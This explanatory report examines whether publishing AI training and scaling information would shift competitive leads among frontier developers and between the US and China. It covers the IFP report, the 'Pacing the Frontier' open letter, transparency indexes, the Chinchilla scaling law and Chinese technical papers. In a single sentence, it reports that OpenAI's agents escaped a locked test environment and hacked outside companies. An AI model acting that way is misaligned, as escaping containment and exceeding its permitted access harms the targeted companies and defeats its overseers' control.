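# Would disclosing how AI is trained and scaled change which firms and countries lead?

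## The argument over disclosure, and the terms it uses

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leaders in China. Most publish little about how they train their models or what makes each new model better than the last. A common reason they give is that other companies, or China, could use the information to catch up. Governments and outside researchers therefore have to judge how fast AI is improving, and why, mostly from the finished products.

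On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, called the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable" in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the leading developers in both countries probably already understand the general facts about AI progress, so publishing those facts is unlikely to change who is ahead. They made an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

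IFP was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter published on 28 July 2026 by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

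The letter's signatories drew as much attention as its text. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted an early count in which signatories made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. The letter's timing also helped, because it followed two disclosures described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies.

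The letter does not ask companies to publish anything about training. It is relevant to disclosure because somebody has to know how fast automated research is moving before deciding whether to pace it. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, made this connection in a statement that thezvi reprinted. He wanted to begin with more transparency about training and the pace of progress, on the grounds that the public cannot decide democratically about things it has no information on.

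IFP came to the question of disclosure by trying to check the letter. It found three claims there: that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. Fist and Khan, in a shorter account for the blog Noahpinion, call these claims implicit. IFP judged that the first has some empirical support and that the other two are hard to measure, though it could not rule them out. The companies hold much of the evidence that would settle the matter, and the first of the IFP report's 23 recommendations is that they publish it.

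### What training involves

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how the developer produced them.

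*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For a single training run the sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip actually performs × seconds of training

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the standard database of these figures. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

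Developers use that compute in stages. In *pre-training*, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluent language but does not make it a dependable problem-solver. *Post-training* covers the stages that follow. The most important of these for this subject is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the developer sets the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, the program marks each one, and training shifts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Because no person has to mark the attempts, a developer can run this at great scale. Fist and colleagues describe RLVR as a key driver of recent progress, and say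 that people outside the companies poorly understand how its scale and scope affect what models can do.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer needs access to those answers, which a public service may provide, but not to the strong model's weights or its *training recipe*, the detailed procedure, data choices and settings needed to reproduce the training. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission, which IFP wants the US government to help American companies resist.

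Finally, *automated AI R&D* is the use of AI systems to carry out AI research and development. Fist and colleagues apply the term to any use of AI that speeds up this work, including when a programmer lets a model write test code. They reserve "fully automated" for cases where AI systems run the whole process.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, gives the most practical reason for outsiders to want to know how AI is trained and scaled. AI progress comes from more compute and better know-how. Compute needs chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build and which governments can restrict. Know-how is not limited in this way. Physical limits could eventually slow progress if most of the recent gains came from compute. If most came from know-how, capabilities could keep advancing rapidly and leave governments little time to react. Nobody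 can work out how much each contributed without knowing how much compute went into the leading models.

### How publication narrowed

Developers used to publish much more. When OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it described the architecture (how the model's parts fit together), the training recipe and the data in detail. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Fist and colleagues cite both as evidence that openness was recently the norm in the American industry.

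By 2023 the norm had changed. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model's test results at length but withheld its architecture, its training compute and how its dataset was built, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The safety reason could hold even for a company with no rivals. IFP's argument addresses the competitive reason, which depends entirely on what rivals would learn.

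The most systematic record of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. Their average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first year's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each.

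The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change, though by how much is hard to say. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. The 2024 average was also higher because companies sent in their own transparency reports. That year, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit one, compared with 30% in 2025. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. These drops look too large to be explained by the new scoring alone.

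The total score matters less to the question of who leads than where the gaps in disclosure are, because the 100 indicators also cover topics such as water use and terms of service. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

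The two Chinese companies also did poorly, DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26, although both release their models' weights for anyone to download. Weights reveal little about the data, compute and procedure used to produce them. Fist and colleagues treat publishing weights and publishing methods as separate issues, each with its own benefits and drawbacks, and their argument is about methods and measurements.

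The 2025 scores describe models that are now old, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Newer evidence points the same way, at least on training compute. Epoch's database has no training compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Where leading models do have a figure, it is an outside estimate; Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no model on her timeline whose developer had reported the number. Such estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. The highest in the database is about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An error of up to a factor of 30 in either direction would put the true number between 31 septillion and 28,000 septillion, a range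 too wide to help much in separating the effect of compute from that of know-how.

Disclosure has increased somewhat since IFP's report. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute.

### IFP's argument

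Fist and colleagues list five categories of information that they would like companies to share, but their case about competition rests on a simpler division. An *industry-level metric* is a regularity or typical quantity that holds across developers, such as a general scaling law for RLVR, and it reveals no single company's position. A *company-level metric* is a figure about one developer, for example how it divides its compute between pre-training, RLVR and serving customers. A *breakthrough* is a new method that gives a large gain and that at least some leading rivals do not yet have. The argument treats each of these differently, and it comes down to four premises:

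1. Most or all frontier developers in the United States and China probably understand the industry-level metrics well already.
2. Publishing what rivals already know does not change the balance of capabilities, either among American companies or between the two countries.
3. For company-level figures on automated AI R&D, the public interest outweighs the commercial sensitivity.
4. Some breakthroughs, particularly ones that non-US companies lack, may be unsuited to public release.

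If the first two premises both hold, companies can publish industry-level metrics without changing anyone's rank. IFP never states the second premise, but relies on it to get from "likely well understood" to "unlikely to alter the balance". Both phrases express judgments of probability.

Premise 3 can't rely on the argument from shared knowledge, because a company's rivals may not know its own figures. IFP accepts that the figures are commercially sensitive and weighs that against what the public would gain. It calls the automation of AI research a matter of "extraordinary public interest", because the government and the public need to see how far it has gone to prepare a policy response. This premise could be true even if disclosure harmed a company.

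Premise 4 limits the other three. The authors are concerned there with American strategic interest and AI leadership, so they single out knowledge that companies outside the United States do not have. Elsewhere in the report, they say they generally prefer public disclosure, but that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable to share only with the US government.

IFP is asking companies to publish this information voluntarily and explicitly opposes a legal mandate. It wants employees to press their own leadership to share the information, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to help make sharing it common practice again. It would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to risk management, such as the safety frameworks that companies follow and the documents that set out how a model should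 behave. Each company would still decide for itself what to publish about scaling laws, compute budgets and the share of research that AI performs.

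## What kinds of information could be disclosed

How much a rival gains from a disclosure depends on who owns the information, how specific it is and how new it is. *Ownership* distinguishes industry-level from company-level information. *Specificity* ranges from the fact that an effect exists, to its measured size, to the procedure that produces it. *Novelty* depends on how many leading rivals already know the information.

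Suppose a developer finds that training on a new kind of programming task also makes its models better at legal work. It could publish only that finding, or add that the gain was eight points on a particular test. It could also publish the tasks, code and settings, which would let a rival with enough compute repeat the work.

The main kinds of information compare roughly like this:

| Kind of information | Whose it is | How specific it is | How new it is to leading rivals |
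|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-level metric | The whole industry's | An effect or its size | Often old, but not always |
| Company-level metric | One company's | A size | New, though rivals may have estimates |
| Training recipe | One company's | The full procedure | A mix of standard and new parts |
| Failed experiment | One company's | Usually that an effect is absent | New to anyone who has not tried it |
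| Breakthrough | One company's, or a few companies' | Any level | New to at least some of them, by definition |
| Model weights | One company's | Not a description at all | New, unless the company has released them |

Companies can treat nearly all of this as secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists architecture, training data, compute, research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work" among the things that US law may protect. A rival who learns that a method failed at scale can skip the experiment and save the compute and researchers' time it would have used. Hattingh adds that the mere fact that a developer is pursuing a capability, or has reached it, can be a trade secret, so revealing a breakthrough can be sensitive even if the method stays private.

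### Why methods differ from weights

Weights are a finished product, so they don't fit on the scale of specificity. A published method helps only developers who have the compute, data and staff to use it. They still have to pay for a training run, but they can reuse the method for their next model. Developers can use published weights without a training run, but the weights lose value as better models arrive.

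Methods are also harder to keep secret than weights. Chinchilla, a language model described in the worked example below, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The most valuable finding behind it fits in one sentence, and any researcher who knew it could take it to a new job.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based a proposal on this difference. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make nearly all frontier research public, including algorithms and code, but keep the weights in data centres that could send out only about one megabyte a second. The group considers algorithms extremely difficult to protect because people can memorise them. It guesses very roughly that about 14% of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers had to stay on site with no outside communication.

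Publishing every method would go far beyond what IFP recommends. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is sympathetic to the idea. Its author, a member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, nonetheless accepts that it would essentially wipe out the companies' very valuable intellectual property and require the US to give up much of its lead over China. IFP can call the competitive concerns manageable only because most of the information it wants disclosed is less specific than a method.

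### IFP's five categories

IFP built its list on earlier work by the Elasticity Institute and by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. IFP would like companies to share five categories of information:

1. **General AI capabilities and the science of AI.** This includes scaling laws, how much each factor contributes to progress, and the best theoretical division of compute.
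2. **Capabilities relevant to automating AI R&D.** These are test results on tasks such as writing code, running experiments and managing research.
3. **Each company's own automation of AI R&D.** Examples are how much work AI does, how often people review it, how the company actually divides its compute, and what data it trains on.
4. **Risk management and incidents.** Companies would describe how they handle the risks of automation and what has gone wrong.
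5. **Model behaviour specifications.** These documents set out the values and rules that a model should follow.

Risk plans and behaviour specifications reveal little about how to train a better model, so the argument about competition is mostly about the other three categories. IFP appears to use "industry-level technical metrics" to mean the first one, since it describes both in almost the same words. But several items in that category are not industry-level in any ordinary sense.

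One kind of information is how well *internally deployed* models perform on long tasks. A company's own staff use these models, in some cases before the public can. If a model is unreleased, its score is information about one company that rivals cannot get by running the test themselves. A second kind is how well models write code, which anyone can measure for a public model but only the developer can measure for an unreleased one.

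IFP also lists improvements in continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after training) and in sample efficiency (how much it learns from each example). Progress across the industry would be an industry-level fact, but a large improvement at a single company would be a breakthrough, which IFP treats as an exception.

The best split of compute between pre-training and RLVR is harder to classify. IFP puts the theoretical optimum in its first category and each company's actual split in its third. But the optimum depends on a company's methods, so a developer that gets more out of each hour of RLVR than its rivals will have a different best split.

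Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give an example of a published optimum for dividing compute between training stages. They trained small chess models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and varied how much compute went into each stage. Their fitted law put the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20% for smaller budgets and 28% for larger ones when the goal was to solve a puzzle at the first attempt. When each model had 16 attempts, extra pre-training often helped more. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the returns to reinforcement learning depend on total compute and on how the starting model and the set of problems interact.

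A frontier developer that published its own measured optimum would therefore reveal something about its models and training tasks. The broader finding, that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, reveals much less. IFP's list of theoretical optima also includes the share for serving customers, which must depend partly on how many customers a company has.

The third category is meant to cover individual companies. Most of its items are sizes, such as the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments. Training data is closer to a recipe, depending on how much detail the company gives. IFP also asks each company to break down its progress in units of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed baseline. A rival could use this breakdown to see how much of a company's progress came from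 better methods and how much from more chips.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that details of compute allocation could expose a company's research strategy, and that disclosure could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before the model's release. They recommend normalised or high-level summaries. For instance, a company could state that the compute it uses for automated research has doubled since January, without giving the amount.

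### What the Chinchilla paper gave away

Scaling laws are the most natural example of industry-level knowledge, and the best-known one shows what a rival can learn from a publication. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained over 400 models to find out how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text.

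They used a standard approximation for the compute that a training run needs:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in operations, N is the number of *parameters* (for this purpose, the model's weights) and D is the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running the model on one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the approximation with a full count for six model sizes and found differences of at most 10%.

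They then fitted a formula for the model's error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The fitted value is 1.69.
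- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. Doubling the number of parameters cuts this term by about 21%.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of tokens cuts this term by about 18%.

DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher. The team trained Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model with more data would do better at similar cost, and the formula gives these predictions for the two:

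| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Perfect predictor's loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the predicted loss by about 0.03, but its extra text lowered it by about 0.09. Chinchilla used slightly more compute by this approximation, but that hardly affects the result. With 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the compute equal, its predicted loss would still be 1.94.

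Although the difference was only 0.05, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it cheaper to run. The new balance of size and data accounted for only part of the improvement, because the team had also switched to a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

A rival that had seen only the form of the law, without the numbers, would have learned that model size and data contribute separately and that each brings diminishing returns. It could then have designed the experiments and fitted its own constants. In one of the paper's three methods, the largest training runs used 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. The method needs many such runs, but a company able to train a model like Gopher could probably afford them.

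The constants would save the rival some of this work, but they transfer poorly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some constants in their scaling laws depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. A rival with different data and a different way of splitting text would need to fit the formula again.

The *allocation rule* was worth much more. It follows from finding the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C:

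N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). The paper's fit gives a = 0.46 and b = 0.54, and its other two methods put both within 0.01 of 0.50. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much text. In practice the rule comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

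Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had published a different rule, under which most new compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and their developers trained each on about 300 billion tokens. Under the later rule, all three were far too large for the compute used to train them.

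According to the fitted formula, a developer that kept to 280 billion parameters would need about 750 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss, at roughly twice Chinchilla's compute. The new rule saves more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 the change of rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, assuming that developers had followed the old rule before and the new one afterwards. The rule was the most valuable part of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, as well as the shortest and easiest to copy. It also transfers well. When they repeated the analysis on a different collection of web text and on computer code, they again found that model size and training data should grow at similar rates.

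### Errors in the published fit

The constants in the paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit without DeepMind's data. They converted one of the paper's charts into a format that stores each point's position and colour, and used it to reconstruct the model size, compute and loss of about 240 training runs. The published formula matched these runs badly for two reasons. The paper rounded β to 0.28, whereas comments in its source file gave 0.2849. The fitting software also stopped too early because of a mistake in its settings, which the DeepMind team confirmed.

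As a result, the formula put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla. The replication gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which are consistent with a ratio of 20. With unrounded values, the corrected formula predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but the gap is less than half as wide as before.

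The error would have done a rival little harm. For Gopher's compute, the optimal model size was 40 billion parameters under the original fit and is about 72 billion under the corrected one, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. By the corrected formula, a developer that chose 40 billion would have wasted about a tenth of its compute, far less than a developer still following the 2020 rule was wasting.

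The replication also shows that a publication can disclose more than its authors intended. A company that releases a chart may be releasing the data behind it, so how specific a disclosure is depends on its figures and files as well as its text.

Researchers still widely use the Chinchilla approach, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). But developers often depart from the rule of 20 on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because each answer will then cost less. Its chosen ratio of text to model size is a company-level fact that gives rivals a hint of how much use the company expects.

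### The test for an industry-level metric

A metric counts as industry-level if different developers, using their own data and methods, would get roughly the same answer, and if nobody can infer any one company's budget, methods or plans from the published figure.

The Chinchilla allocation rule meets both conditions. Its fitted constants are less general because they depend on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters in one company's newest model doesn't meet both conditions, and neither does an unreleased model's score on long tasks. The best split of compute between pre-training and RLVR can meet them if stated as a trend or a wide range, but probably not if stated as one developer's exact optimum.

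Averages can still reveal information about individual companies because there are so few frontier developers. If three companies publish their average spending on RLVR, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. A range or a year-old figure would reveal less.

Neither condition requires that rivals already know the metric. The allocation rule would have passed this test in early 2022, when most large models were far from following it, and publishing it greatly helped the developers who had missed it. IFP therefore needs separate evidence for its first premise, that leading developers already understand the industry-level metrics.

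## What leading American and Chinese developers already know

IFP cites no survey or other source for its claim that "most or all" frontier developers probably understand these metrics. However, Chinese developers publish long technical papers about their models, and researchers at Meta have published a large study of how reinforcement learning scales. These publications support the claim well for pre-training, but only partly for RLVR.

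### Four meanings of "already known"

The claim that rivals already know a metric could mean any of four things:

1. *Every leading developer knows it.* Publishing the metric then tells none of them anything new.
2. *Most leading developers know it.* Publishing helps the rest, and one of them may be close behind the leader.
3. *They all know it equally precisely.* If a company knows only that reinforcement learning deserves somewhere between 10% and 40% of its compute, it would gain from a rival's figure of 25%.
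4. *Each knows that the others know it.* A company that wrongly believes it alone has found a regularity will guard it as a secret, even though publishing it would cost nothing.

IFP claims only that most developers already know the metric, and doesn't say how precisely they know it. Its conclusion needs slightly more than that, because the balance would still change if publication let one uninformed Chinese developer overtake an American one. Companies may keep quiet about things that are no longer secret because they don't know what their rivals know, but that uncertainty doesn't affect what a rival would gain from disclosure.

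### What Chinese developers publish

Most leading Chinese models are *mixtures of experts*. Each contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Training compute therefore depends much more on the number of *active* parameters, those used for a given token, than on the total.

Chinese developers were publishing scaling laws by 2024, when Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek measured training compute as C = MD. D is the number of tokens, and M is the number of training operations per token, excluding the embedding layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers. M replaces 6N in the Chinchilla formula, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters. This lets the formula work for mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Researchers still use it for these models, for example in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026).

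At the end of 2024, DeepSeek published the cost of training a whole model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to about $5.6 million.

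Later papers are nearly as open about size and data. They include *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Anyone can estimate the pre-training compute of these models as 6 × active parameters × tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
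| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are rough because they leave out post-training and some of the work of processing long texts, but they are far better than the outside estimates for leading American models. Dividing V3's compute by its chip-hours gives an average speed of about 340 trillion operations per second for each of DeepSeek's chips.

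DeepSeek also publishes much of its training recipe. For V4-Pro, it gives the peak learning rate (0.0002), which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the largest batch size (94.4 million tokens), which is the amount of text processed between updates. Unlike the V3 report, the V4 paper's chapter on pre-training does not give chip-hours.

A company could record all of these company-level figures without understanding the regularities that hold across the industry. How it chose its designs is better evidence of that understanding, because good choices at this scale depend on predictions from smaller experiments.

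*Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot used scaling laws to choose the model's architecture. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a blog summary of the paper, describes two of the results. With compute held fixed, adding experts consistently lowered the model's loss. Doubling the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. But it raised the computation needed to run the model on very long texts by 83%, so Moonshot used half as many heads as DeepSeek had.

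A year later, Moonshot reported in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its new model had about 2.5 times K2's "overall scaling efficiency", meaning the new methods should get as much from one unit of compute as the old ones got from 2.5. This measure is very close to the measure of effective compute that IFP wants companies to publish. To calculate it, Moonshot almost certainly had to know how performance rises with compute under both sets of methods.

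Alibaba's Qwen team works similarly. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how the team chose between designs by training smaller models and checking its scaling-law predictions where they were most likely to fail. The team also trained test models with the learning rate set to several times its best value. Problems that would normally appear late in a large run appeared early in these tests.

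The evidence is strong that the leading Chinese developers know the general regularities of pre-training and can measure new ones when their designs change. It is weaker for smaller Chinese companies, which publish less or copy designs that others have tested.

### What they publish about reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's papers show the company learning how much to spend on post-training. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of its pre-training total, though the model also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. One of those, R1-Zero, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of V3's pre-training total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

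DeepSeek spent that budget on 85,000 prompts and over 1,800 *environments*, simulated settings in which a model can act and a program can check the outcome. It also explained how it kept training stable at this scale. In a mixture of experts, for example, the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that updates its weights can send the same text to different experts, so that training adjusts experts that had no part in the attempt. DeepSeek records which experts the model used for each attempt and uses the same ones during the update.

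The 2026 papers describe a newer approach that DeepSeek and Moonshot now share. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate "teacher" models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning on each, and then distilled them into one model. Moonshot did much the same for K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, reports that Moonshot used nine teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It also reports that during training and evaluation Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can act safely.

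DeepSeek credits the distillation method partly to Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. It credits OpenAI with a trick that stabilised V4's training by capping extreme values inside the network. DeepSeek also found its own trick, choosing the experts for each batch using a slightly older copy of the weights. The company admits that it doesn't fully understand why either trick works. AI developers commonly know that an effect exists and how to use it without being able to explain it.

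These papers leave little doubt that leading Chinese developers can run reinforcement learning at scale. But the most detailed public evidence on how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning adds comes from an American company.

### How reinforcement learning scales

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first large systematic study of the subject. Meta led the work, which used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. The team mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems kept out of training, 16 times each, and the team recorded its *pass rate*, the average share of correct attempts.

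The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after spending C units of compute on reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the amount of compute that achieves half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

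The ceiling matters because a method that does better in a small experiment can do worse in a large one. For example, two hypothetical recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches half its gain at 10,000 chip-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 5,000 chip-hours.

| Chip-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
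| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90,000 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

A developer that stopped after 5,000 hours would choose Y, even though it does worse in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues found real methods whose ranking reverses in this way. They could also detect the reversal early by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and extending it. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same training run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

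The team combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a ceiling of 0.61. It did better than the team's versions of recipes published by Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax, although all four companies may since have moved on to better ones.

ScaleRL contains no new methods. Its loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, came from MiniMax. So did a fix for rounding differences that cause the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The fix uses more precise numbers in the model's last layer, and it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. It made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, but it still helped the larger one.

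Anyone can now use the general form of this curve, and surveys of the field already teach it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), updated since Meta's study came out, explains the formula and the main findings in about a page. A frontier developer would therefore tell its rivals nothing new by disclosing that returns to RLVR follow an S-shaped curve.

The constants are much less public. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems at a time, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Khatri and colleagues left for future work a law that also covers model size, pre-training compute and the amount of reinforcement learning data. IFP wants companies to share that sort of general scaling law for RLVR. Academic groups have begun work on parts of the problem. *IsoCompute Playbook*, for example, includes experiments run on a Carnegie Mellon University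 cluster. But universities can't test the largest models.

### How knowledge spreads

A developer can learn an industry-level metric even if no rival publishes it, most reliably by measuring it. Meta's study used about a seventh as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3, although Meta's chips were faster. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a study like this, and it has good reason to run one before spending far more on a full training run.

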